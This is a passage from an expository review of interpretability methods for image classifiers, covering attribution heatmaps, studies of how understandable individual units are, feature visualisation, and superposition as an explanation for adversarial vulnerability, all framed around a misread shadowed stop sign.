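Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that theirs was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under four other sets of conditions. Such proofs justify a rule for dividing a change in output among the inputs, but they don't guarantee that the result answers an investigator's question.

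### Scores that start inside the network

Grad-CAM uses the channels of a convolutional layer, normally the last one, instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the chosen output over all Z positions in each channel Aᵏ, which gives the channel a weight:

weight(k) = (1/Z) · Σ ∂F / ∂Aᵏ(i, j)

They then add up the weighted channels and set negative totals to zero:

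map(i, j) = ReLU( Σ weight(k) · Aᵏ(i, j) )

If F is the stop logit minus the speed-limit logit, the map shows only evidence for "stop". The investigator has to reverse the subtraction to see the evidence for "speed limit".

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In the small sign classifier, each cell would cover 4 by 4 pixels of the photograph, so the map could hardly separate a shadow's edge from the letter it crosses. Earlier layers give finer maps, but these are noisier and worse at distinguishing between classes. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, multiply fine maps from early layers by coarse ones from later layers to get some of the advantages of both.

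Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total, which they call relevance, to stay the same in every layer. Their basic rule divides the relevance R of each unit j among the units i that feed into it, in proportion to each one's activation a times its weight w:

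R(i) = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ ) · R(j)

If a unit with a relevance of 2 receives +6 from one input and −2 from another, their shares are 3 and −1.

The shares become huge when the contributions nearly cancel, so a variant called LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator. Another variant, LRP-αβ, treats positive and negative contributions separately. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* combined the two, using LRP-ε for the fully connected layer and LRP-αβ for the convolutional ones. Bach and colleagues define LRP by its constraints and accept that several formulas can meet them, so two LRP heatmaps of the same prediction may differ. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can also give different scores for two networks whose outputs are identical for every input.

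### Shapley-based scores

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. To apply them to an image, a program starts from a baseline, switches the n parts of the image to their actual values one at a time, and records how much F changes at each switch. The score of part i is its average change over all possible orders:

score(i) = (1/n!) · Σ [ F(earlier parts and i) − F(earlier parts) ]

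A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 parts, so nobody can try every order. Programs estimate the scores from samples or gradients, or use larger regions as the parts.

The calculation is easy with two parts. In one version of the example, the clear sign has a margin of +5, the shadow or the blur alone lowers it to +3, and both together lower it to −1. The shadow lowers the margin by two points if it is added first and by four if it is added after the blur, so its score is the average, −3. The blur's score is also −3.

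These averages hide the extra damage that the shadow and the blur do together. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) criticises most heatmap methods for scoring features singly and missing groups that act jointly. It uses second derivatives to find such groups, along with the Harsanyi dividend, which isolates a joint effect. In this example the dividend is −1 − 3 − 3 + 5 = −2. The shadow and the blur each remove two points on their own, and their combination removes another two.

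Sound methods can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output that equals the smaller of two inputs, where the baseline values are 0 and 0 and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline. Shapley scores give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

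### Watermarks in pictures of cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps depend more on what a network has learned or on how the test picture looks. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was informative about which animal was shown. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. For each version, they trained small convolutional networks on five random splits of the pictures, with five random starts for each split.

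The networks trained with an informative watermark used it. Their AUC was 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, 0.86 on pictures without any, and 0.79 on pictures with uninformative ones. Networks trained with uninformative watermarks scored about 0.89 on all three sets of pictures.

Clark and colleagues then ran every network on the same test pictures, once with the watermark and once without. They drew heatmaps with Integrated Gradients, both variants of LRP, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley-based scores from gradients) and deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation. For each heatmap they calculated how strongly the watermark's area stood out:

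relative importance = average |score| in the watermark's area / average |score| in the whole picture

The ratio was typically about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, regardless of the network's training pictures. The table shows how much of the variance in this ratio each factor explained.

| Factor | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
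|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark present in the test picture | 45% | 64% | 63% | 67% | 54% |
| Watermark informative or uninformative in training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Watermark informative, uninformative or absent in training | 31% | 11% | 10% | 8% | 15% |

The middle row matters most for detecting spurious cues, because it shows that a person looking at the heatmaps could hardly tell a network that used the watermark as evidence for "dog" from one whose training gave no reason to do so. Training had some influence, though, since the bottom row shows that the watermark stood out most for networks trained without watermarks.

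For comparison, the researchers applied a standard edge filter to the pictures, without any network. The results looked similar to the heatmaps, and the presence of the watermark explained 39% of the variance in them.

Next, they stored the same pictures with the numbers reversed, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, and trained new networks, which performed about as well. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to its area instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for networks trained with watermarks. This is largely because of the formula. The usual baseline is all zeros, so each score includes the pixel's own value as a factor, and reversing the numbers gives bright pixels low values.

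Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one type of network for each task and used default settings. They also ignored the sign of the scores, which may contain some of the missing information. Watermarks also affected the networks trained without them, whose AUC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half the pictures had watermarks. Some of the importance those heatmaps gave the watermark may therefore be correct. Even a perfect heatmap would show only which pixels affected the output, not whether the network had learned to treat them as evidence for a class. It therefore could not distinguish a shadow that the network had learned to use as a spurious cue from one that disturbed its output.

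In a second experiment, closer to the case image, Clark and colleagues used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. They brightened or darkened whole pictures and measured how important lightness was relative to hue and saturation. With every method except deconvolution, lightness scored as more important in brightened pictures and less important in darkened ones, regardless of its role in training.

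A heatmap of the case image might therefore highlight the shadow's border because it is a sharp edge, whether or not the border caused the error. The inside of the shadow might stay dim on the heatmap because it is dark in the image. The experiments used neither road signs nor partial shadows, so the strength of these effects on road signs is unknown.

### The horse photographs again

Given the watermark results, a bright copyright tag in a heatmap of a horse photograph is poor evidence that the horse classifier relied on the tag. Clark and colleagues took their LRP settings from Lapuschkin and colleagues' study of that classifier, and the watermark stood out even for networks that had learned nothing from watermarks. The edited photographs are still good evidence, because removing or adding the tag changed the label.

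The heatmap did draw attention to a tag that nobody had noticed. Better settings might make LRP more reliable, but Clark and colleagues reply that choosing them usually requires pictures for which someone already knows the right heatmap. Two months after Clark and colleagues' paper, Delzer and Bender still read heatmaps in the older way. They presented LRP heatmaps of faces, in which a watermark stood out, as clear evidence that a network had learned to use the watermark for the label "not smiling". The network may well have done so, but a heatmap alone can't establish it.

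### Earlier tests of heatmaps

Researchers have suspected since at least 2018 that heatmaps mostly show edges. That year, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should then change completely. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

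With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised the weights in several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and got similar results.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that maps from methods that leave the gradients unmodified change when the network's weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the test depends on the task. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A picture of a single bird has little else to highlight, so the map for a random network can look reasonable too.

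Passing such a test is only a minimum requirement. Integrated Gradients scores depend on the weights, but they barely distinguished informative watermarks from uninformative ones.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tried a more practical test with photographs of dogs and X-rays of hands and knees. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as dependent on the cue if adding it switched the network's prediction to that class for more than 85% of other pictures, and as normal if every cue did so for less than 10%.

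When the researchers knew which cue to look for, heatmaps could reveal the tag and the stripes, but they were less effective for blur. This is a problem for the case image because blur is one of the suspected causes. The heatmaps also highlighted cues that the network did not use. An engineer who didn't suspect a cue would have to compare heatmaps of pictures without it, and when the researchers did this, they could not reliably tell networks that relied on the cue from normal ones.

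*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. Its method also compares explanations from networks that depend on a cue with explanations from networks that don't. Someone with a single suspect network can't make this comparison.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that complete and linear attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing on some questions about how a network would respond to a changed input. Running the network on changed inputs can answer these questions directly.

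In the worked example, relighting only the shaded paint would leave the margin at −1, although an investigator might expect it to fall to about −4.3 because the paint has a score of +3.3. Relighting the paint removes its remaining contrast with the letters, but that contrast was already too low to affect the margin.

### Whether heatmaps help people

Early studies were encouraging. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their heatmaps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made the same predictions. However, those heatmaps came from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation and later failed the test with random weights. The explanations in the husky study by Ribeiro and colleagues also helped most students notice the snow, though snow is easy to see.

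In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only predictions. The researchers told half the participants about possible spurious cues. None of the explanations helped the other half detect that the classifier relied on such a cue. Among those who had been told, the only method that helped was one that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named, and it helped only when the cue was visible. The researchers also cite a large 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures.

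People may also misjudge which heatmaps are accurate. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that someone who expects to see a tumour highlighted may reject a heatmap that highlights a small cross at the bottom of the X-ray, even if the network relies on that cross.

Average Drop, a popular automatic measure of heatmap quality, keeps only the highlighted parts of a picture and checks how much the network's confidence falls. A map that highlights everything therefore gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues found that a map with the same value at all but two pixels scored about as well as real heatmaps. They also compared measures on pictures of shapes against busy, uninformative backgrounds, where they knew which pixels should count. Average Drop agreed least with those known pixels.

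### Explanations in words

A phrase can name things that are hard to see in a heatmap, such as a habitat or a blurred background. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) describes FaithTrace, a method that finds phrases to explain the predictions of an ordinary image classifier. It relies on CLIP, which compares pictures with text.

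A linear formula converts the classifier's last internal representation of the image, z, into the form that CLIP uses. The researchers fitted this formula on a fifth of ImageNet's training pictures. A program can then measure the similarity s between the image and any phrase t, and calculate the direction v in which z would have to move to match the phrase better. The influence of the phrase is the rate at which the logit F of the predicted class rises in that direction:

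v(t) = ∂s / ∂z

influence(t) = (∂F / ∂z) · v(t) / ‖v(t)‖

For each prediction, a language model given only the predicted label generates 100 phrases, and a model given both the label and the picture generates another 30. FaithTrace outputs the phrases with the most influence.

Yamauchi and colleagues tested the method on 100 misclassified pictures for each of five classifiers. They compared it with a random choice of phrases and with two earlier methods. Text-To-Concept picks the phrases most similar to the picture, and TEXTER picks those most similar to a generated image of the features that mattered most. These are the results for the top three phrases with a ResNet-50:

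| Method | Average influence | Phrases with negative influence |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.027 | 71.3% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.021 | 25.3% |
| TEXTER | 0.035 | 18.3% |
| FaithTrace | 0.069 | 0.7% |

FaithTrace was almost bound to win this comparison, because it selects phrases by the same quantity that the test measures. It also did best when the researchers moved z by larger amounts, but they moved it in the same directions, and neither test changed the photographs.

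A classifier mislabelled one picture of a jay as "little blue heron". The earlier methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion", which could describe almost any bird. FaithTrace produced "wetland habitat", and most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands. Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the background probably caused the error.

That is plausible, because backgrounds often influence classifiers. But a language model asked about little blue herons would likely mention wetlands whatever the picture showed, and a wetland phrase would probably raise the heron logit for many pictures. The missing test is to put the jay on a different background and see whether the label changes.

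For the case image, the suggested phrases would mostly describe speed-limit signs, such as "black digits" or "red rim". An investigator would have to add "shadow across the sign" and "blurred photograph" to the list. Replacing the logit in the formula with the margin would also make sense, because a phrase that raises both logits equally doesn't explain why one was higher. Even then, a strong influence for "shadow" would be hard to interpret, since the same direction might match "dark", "dirty" or "under a tree".

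### Using a heatmap to choose the next test

A heatmap can still suggest what to test next. In the aeroplane pictures that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined, heatmaps highlighted the strips added at the edges, and editing those strips provided evidence that the classifier relied on them.

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) advise using a picture that contains the suspected cue and explaining the class the cue is supposed to favour. For the case image, this means explaining the speed-limit logit, either alone or as part of the margin. The investigator can then draw the same kind of heatmap for shadowed stop signs that the network reads correctly, and for a copy of the network with random weights. If the shadow's border is equally bright in all of them, the heatmaps give no reason to suspect the border in particular. If a patch of background is bright only in the case image's heatmap, a sensible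 next test is to replace that patch and measure the margin again, even if the investigator first suspected the shadow.

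## Why the units inside the network resist explanation

Edited photographs and heatmaps can show that the shadow changed the label, but not how the network processed the shadow. Examining units one at a time and listing those whose activations changed rarely explains this either. Some units have a clear meaning, but many have several, and a single feature often involves many units at once.

### What a single unit can show

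Much of the research on single units concerns InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in one of the network's early layers that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. A companion article, *Curve Detectors*, reports such units in every vision model the team had explored in detail.

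Several kinds of evidence support this reading. The photographs that activate these units most contain curves in the expected orientation. The units also respond to computer-drawn curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. As a photograph rotates, one unit's response fades while the next unit's rises. The positive weights that connect an earlier curve unit to a later one are also arranged along a curve. When Olah and colleagues set the weights by hand, the resulting units behaved much like the learned ones.

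Curve detectors like these could explain part of the error when a network misreads a German stop sign, which is an octagon, as a speed limit sign, which is a disc. If a shadow with a curved border activated a curve detector, an investigator could follow the connections from there towards the speed-limit logit. However, Olah and colleagues accept that their tests could have missed rare or weak responses to something other than curves. A misread photograph is an unusual input, so a rare response may be what the investigator needs to know about.

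### Units with several meanings

Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some subtle property and concluded that they don't. Images generated to activate the unit show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate features. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

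Polysemantic units make the connections between layers hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, there are 25 possible links between meanings but only one set of weights for all of them. If a polysemantic unit is more active in the case image than in the unshadowed twin, its activation alone doesn't show which of its meanings the shadow triggered.

A single feature can also be spread over many units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, split the activations of two convolutional networks into recurring patterns, each a fixed mixture of a layer's units. They measured how concentrated each pattern d was among the p units of its layer:

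concentration = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the pattern's weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 if one unit carries the whole pattern and 0 if all units share it equally. The average score was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, an older network. In a layer of 256 units, a pattern spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40. Real patterns are uneven, so a few units may matter much more than the rest, but examining any one unit would still miss most of the pattern.

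### Testing whether people understand units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people can understand single units. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people took part, and the experiment covered 767 units from nine networks.

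When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and were trained on anywhere from about one million to 400 million pictures. Neither larger networks nor more data made units easier to understand. People scored slightly lower on the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

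The researchers made the task behind the 80% score as easy as they could. People chose between two photographs, one among the most activating for the unit in ImageNet and the other among the least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used somewhat less extreme photographs for two of the networks, from the 99th percentile of activation, scores dropped sharply. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most, but not how it responds to others. A misread stop sign is unlikely to be among the most activating images for every unit that contributed to the error, so a description based on those images may not apply to the sign.

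People can also choose correctly without understanding the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) includes a control experiment that replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could work out from the weakly activating examples what the unit did not respond to. In the original experiment, they were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the control scores puts the transformer ahead, by about 26 points to 23.

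### What later measurements found

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar images look. Its scores for single units correlated with people's scores at 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The program let them score more than 70 million units in 835 networks.

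The results were less encouraging than those from 2023. More accurate networks tended to have units that were harder to understand, with a correlation of −0.54, and GoogLeNet had the clearest units. Most of the difference between networks came from a group of units that scored little better than chance. The same trend appeared during the training of one ResNet-50, whose average score peaked after the first pass through the training pictures and then fell as accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that simple detectors for colours and shapes develop first and more complex ones later replace them. Because the program imitates the earlier task, it probably rewards the same process of elimination, which would make comparisons between networks less reliable.

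*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found some evidence in the other direction. It used different automatic measures of clarity and compared them with human judgements. By these measures, vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks were usually harder to interpret. The relation between accuracy and clarity therefore seems to depend on the measure and the choice of networks. Neither result suggests that a better sign classifier would automatically be easier to interpret.

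Patterns spread over several units are easier for people to recognise than single units. Colin and colleagues (2024) tested this with a version of the human task that was harder to solve by elimination. For ResNet-50, people chose correctly 76.2% of the time with single units and 85.1% with patterns. For VGG16, the figures were 77.1% and 81.5%. The patterns influenced the networks' output at least as much as the units did, so the gain in clarity didn't come merely from using less important features. Gorton (2024) reports a similar gain from sparse autoencoders, which split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic units into clearer features.

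Newer networks can be hard to explain even when researchers look at such features instead of units. In 2026, Colin and colleagues tested six vision transformers by asking people to click on the part of a new image where a feature was active. On a scale where chance is 50, an ordinary classifier scored 86, while four general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task. An investigator's feeling of having understood a feature is therefore poor evidence that they have.

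### Images generated to activate a unit

Feature visualisation is a popular way to find out what a unit responds to. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The resulting image may show feathers or whiskers. In the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, these images helped people less than ordinary photographs did for every network, and they were almost useless in the harder version of the task.

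Visualisations of what a unit responds to can also be completely wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues added a few units to InceptionV1 that detect whether the input is a photograph or a generated image. The altered network behaves as before on photographs but switches to a different signal on generated images, so a unit that responds to feathers in photographs can produce a visualisation of a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Changing every visualisation in the last layer this way lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same image without losing accuracy.

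Nobody is likely to have tampered with a sign classifier in this way, so a second experiment, on an unaltered InceptionV1, matters more here. Geirhos and colleagues generated images for the output classes and compared the activations from these images with those from photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from a generated cat resembled those from photographs of cats about as much as those from photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. The generated images therefore produce the right output largely through different internal activity, so they are a poor guide to how the network processes a photograph.

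The team also proved that knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least can't guarantee useful predictions about the inputs in between, unless one already knows a great deal about the unit. The proof covers the worst case, and actual units may be easier to predict. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. The case for curve detectors holds up fairly well against this criticism because it also rests on photographs, drawn curves and the weights. A generated image with a dark band would, on its own, be weak evidence that a unit detects shadows.

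### How features come to overlap

Superposition offers an explanation for both polysemantic units and spread-out features. It means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The activations of a layer with n units form a list of n numbers, which is a point in a space with n dimensions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write this list h as a sum of features:

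h = Σ aᵢ · fᵢ + b

Each feature i has a direction fᵢ, usually a mixture of many units, and aᵢ is how strongly the image activates it. The constant b is the same for every image. To detect feature j, a later layer can measure how far h points in the direction fⱼ. If all directions have length 1 and b is zero, it gets:

reading(j) = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · (fᵢ · fⱼ)

The sum covers all features except j. The dot product fᵢ · fⱼ is the overlap between two directions. It is 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Everything after aⱼ is interference, a signal for feature j that comes from other features.

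A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more than n features as directions, some of them must overlap. In two dimensions, for example, three directions can be 120 degrees apart, and each pair has an overlap of −0.5. If one feature is active at 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the network recovers all three values exactly from two numbers. If two features are active at 1, both of their readings fall to 0.5, so the arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

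Many visual features are rare. Most photographs contain neither whiskers nor car fronts, and hardly any contain both, so a network can store the two in overlapping directions with little interference. A unit that contributes to both directions will respond to both cats and cars.

With many features, some overlaps are positive, and ReLU alone doesn't remove the false signals they cause. Adding a negative bias removes these signals if they are small. Suppose a later unit that detects a target feature has a bias of −0.5, so its input must exceed 0.5 before it responds. None of the images in the table contains the target.

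| Other active features | Strength of each | Overlap with the target | Total interference | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.1 for half, −0.1 for half | 0 | 0 |

Thirty weak features together contribute 30 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6, which passes the threshold, so the unit signals something that isn't in the picture. When half of the overlaps are negative, the contributions cancel. An accidental disturbance will usually activate a mixture of features with positive and negative overlaps, but a program that designs an attack can pick features whose overlaps all have the same sign.

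The same arithmetic applies to the margin, which a feature raises or lowers according to the overlap between its direction and the difference between the weights for "stop" and "speed limit". In the worked example, the shadow lowers the margin by four points. Twenty features could cause this if each became more active by 2 and had an overlap of −0.1 with that difference, since 20 × 2 × −0.1 = −4. Each feature would account for only a twentieth of the drop and might be spread over dozens of units.

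### Testing superposition as a cause of errors

Adversarial examples are images with changes so small that people don't notice them, although they alter a network's label. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition is a major cause of such errors, possibly the main one. They tested this first in a toy network that receives 100 numbers, each standing for a feature, compresses them into 20 hidden units and tries to reproduce all 100:

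output = ReLU( Wᵀ · W · x + b )

The network stores more features when they are rarer in the training data. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks with features of different rarity, then attacked each with changes a tenth the size of a typical input. The attacks did more damage to networks that stored more features per hidden unit, with a correlation of about 0.99 when the attacks were calculated directly from the weights. The one exception was that vulnerability dipped when features were arranged in opposite pairs.

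Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse by training new networks on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. These networks resisted attacks better and stored fewer features per hidden unit than ordinary networks trained on equally rare features. In the toy network, then, superposition and robustness each changed when the other was changed. Making features rarer also changes the inputs on which the attack is measured, but they expect this to hide the effect rather than create it.

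For a real network, the researchers used versions of ResNet18, a small relative of ResNet-50, that had received adversarial training of different strengths. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they fitted sparse autoencoders to its layers. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders reproduced the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions had less superposition.

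They then counted how many of the autoencoders' features were active on normal and attacked images. The one-step attack changes the image once, while the stronger attack refines the change over many steps.

| Part of ResNet18 | Normal images | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| First group of layers | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Second group | 62 | 68 | 76 |
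| Third group | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Last group | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last group, the strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as normal images did, as expected if the attack combined many small overlaps. But the one-step attack had almost no effect there. The strong attack's count might also be high because an autoencoder fitted to ordinary activations needs more features to describe any unusual activation.

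Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they relied on indirect measures and that other causes may contribute. They also had no way to change superposition in a real network without changing anything else. The ResNet18 results therefore show that adversarial training probably reduces superposition, but they don't show how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

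In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) asked whether the overlaps predict what an attack will look like. They gave simple linear networks a task in which each input number was evidence for one class, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence. The networks had to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes.

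For an attack that moves the label from class j to class k, the most efficient change δ to the input is proportional to:

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

Wₑ holds the weights leading into the narrow layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the weights from that layer to the two classes. Attacks found by a standard program matched this prediction with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This was expected, because in a linear network the most damaging direction is the same everywhere and easy to find. A more informative result is that none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded when the layer had one dimension for every class.

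They then trained vision transformers on ordinary photographs, with a narrow layer inserted before the output. When one attack turned a truck into a car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", consistent with the overlaps between those classes. The overlaps predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when ten classes were compressed into two dimensions, but only 0.16 when the layer had ten dimensions.

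The two-dimensional network also classified poorly, with an accuracy of 58.7% compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so the strongest evidence comes from networks too inaccurate for practical use. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

Class directions could still interfere with each other in the small sign classifier described at the start, even though its last internal layer has 128 units for 43 classes, enough for the directions to be perpendicular. Earlier layers may store many more features than there are classes, and a network may not use all its dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with a penalty on large weights, ten-class networks with 384 dimensions used only 6 to 29 of them, depending on the penalty's strength. In the networks that used the fewest, the correlation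 between overlaps and side effects rose to 0.79.

### Fragile patterns as a rival explanation

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Elimadi (2026) summarises it in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* as the view that networks rely on patterns that help predict the label in normal images but don't survive small changes. On this view, an attack alters real evidence that people don't notice, rather than creating false signals through overlap.

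Their best-known experiment supports this. Suppose a program changes a picture of a dog very slightly so that a network calls it a cat, and someone then labels the picture "cat". A new network trained on many such pictures learns to recognise ordinary cats, even though the pictures labelled "cat" look like other things to people. The tiny changes must therefore contain some pattern that is actually associated with cats. Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack working through overlaps would also activate mixtures of useful features, from which a new network could learn. This is their interpretation, and they did not test it.

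The two accounts may both be partly right. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature's fragility depends on how the network stores it. The same feature could be harmless if stored in a direction perpendicular to the decision and dangerous if stored in one that overlaps with it. Elimadi connects the accounts differently, proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition.

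To test this, Elimadi used the same kind of toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, including two at which ordinary training kept all 100. But the design made this result likely. The strong features had values of up to 6 and the weak ones up to 0.2, while the attack could change the input by about 1, far exceeding any weak feature. The network also reproduced its input rather than classifying it. Elimadi chose levels of rarity at which adversarial training was already known to remove more features, so the result shows a possible mechanism but not how often it operates.

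If fragile patterns explain the misread stop sign, the shadow disturbed some fine detail that really does distinguish speed-limit signs from stop signs in the training pictures. Under the interference account, it activated features unrelated to speed limits.

Retraining the network from different random starts may not separate these causes, because different copies can develop similar interference. Transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained from different starts developed similar overlaps among their features. In their synthetic task, when the input numbers were independent, 5% of attacks on one network also worked on another. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features, 98% did. Interference could therefore still be the cause even if most retrained copies misread the case image.

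### From tiny changes to a shadow

All of this evidence comes from changes that a program optimised, mostly within tight size limits. A natural shadow is large, follows the shape of whatever casts it, and isn't aimed at the network's weaknesses. Gorton and Lewis, Stevinson and colleagues, and Elimadi did not test shadows, blur or other natural disturbances, so their results don't show whether interference contributes to errors like the one in the case image.

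The earlier sum suggests that it could. Suppose a disturbance activates 30 features whose overlaps with the target are 0.1 or −0.1 at random. If each feature is active at 0.2, at least 28 of the overlaps must be positive for the total to pass 0.5, and the chance of that is about one in 2.3 million. If each is active at 1, only 18 must be positive, and the chance is 18%. A large disturbance may therefore push the total past 0.5 by accident, but a small one is very unlikely to do so unless it is designed to. This calculation assumes that the overlaps are independent and equally strong, which is unlikely in a real network.

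Training may also reduce the overlaps that matter most. In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic task, features that often occurred together ended up in perpendicular directions, so they could not interfere with each other. But training on very few shaded stop signs would do little to separate the features for shadow borders from those for letters.

Zhong and colleagues used a search to position their shadows but kept them as large and dark as real ones, so these shadows would suit a direct test of whether interference causes the errors. Researchers could compare harmful shadows with harmless ones of the same size and darkness on the same signs, and count the features each activates. If interference is the cause, the harmful shadows should activate more features unrelated to the sign or the shadow, and suppressing those features should restore the margin.

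## Following the error through features and circuits

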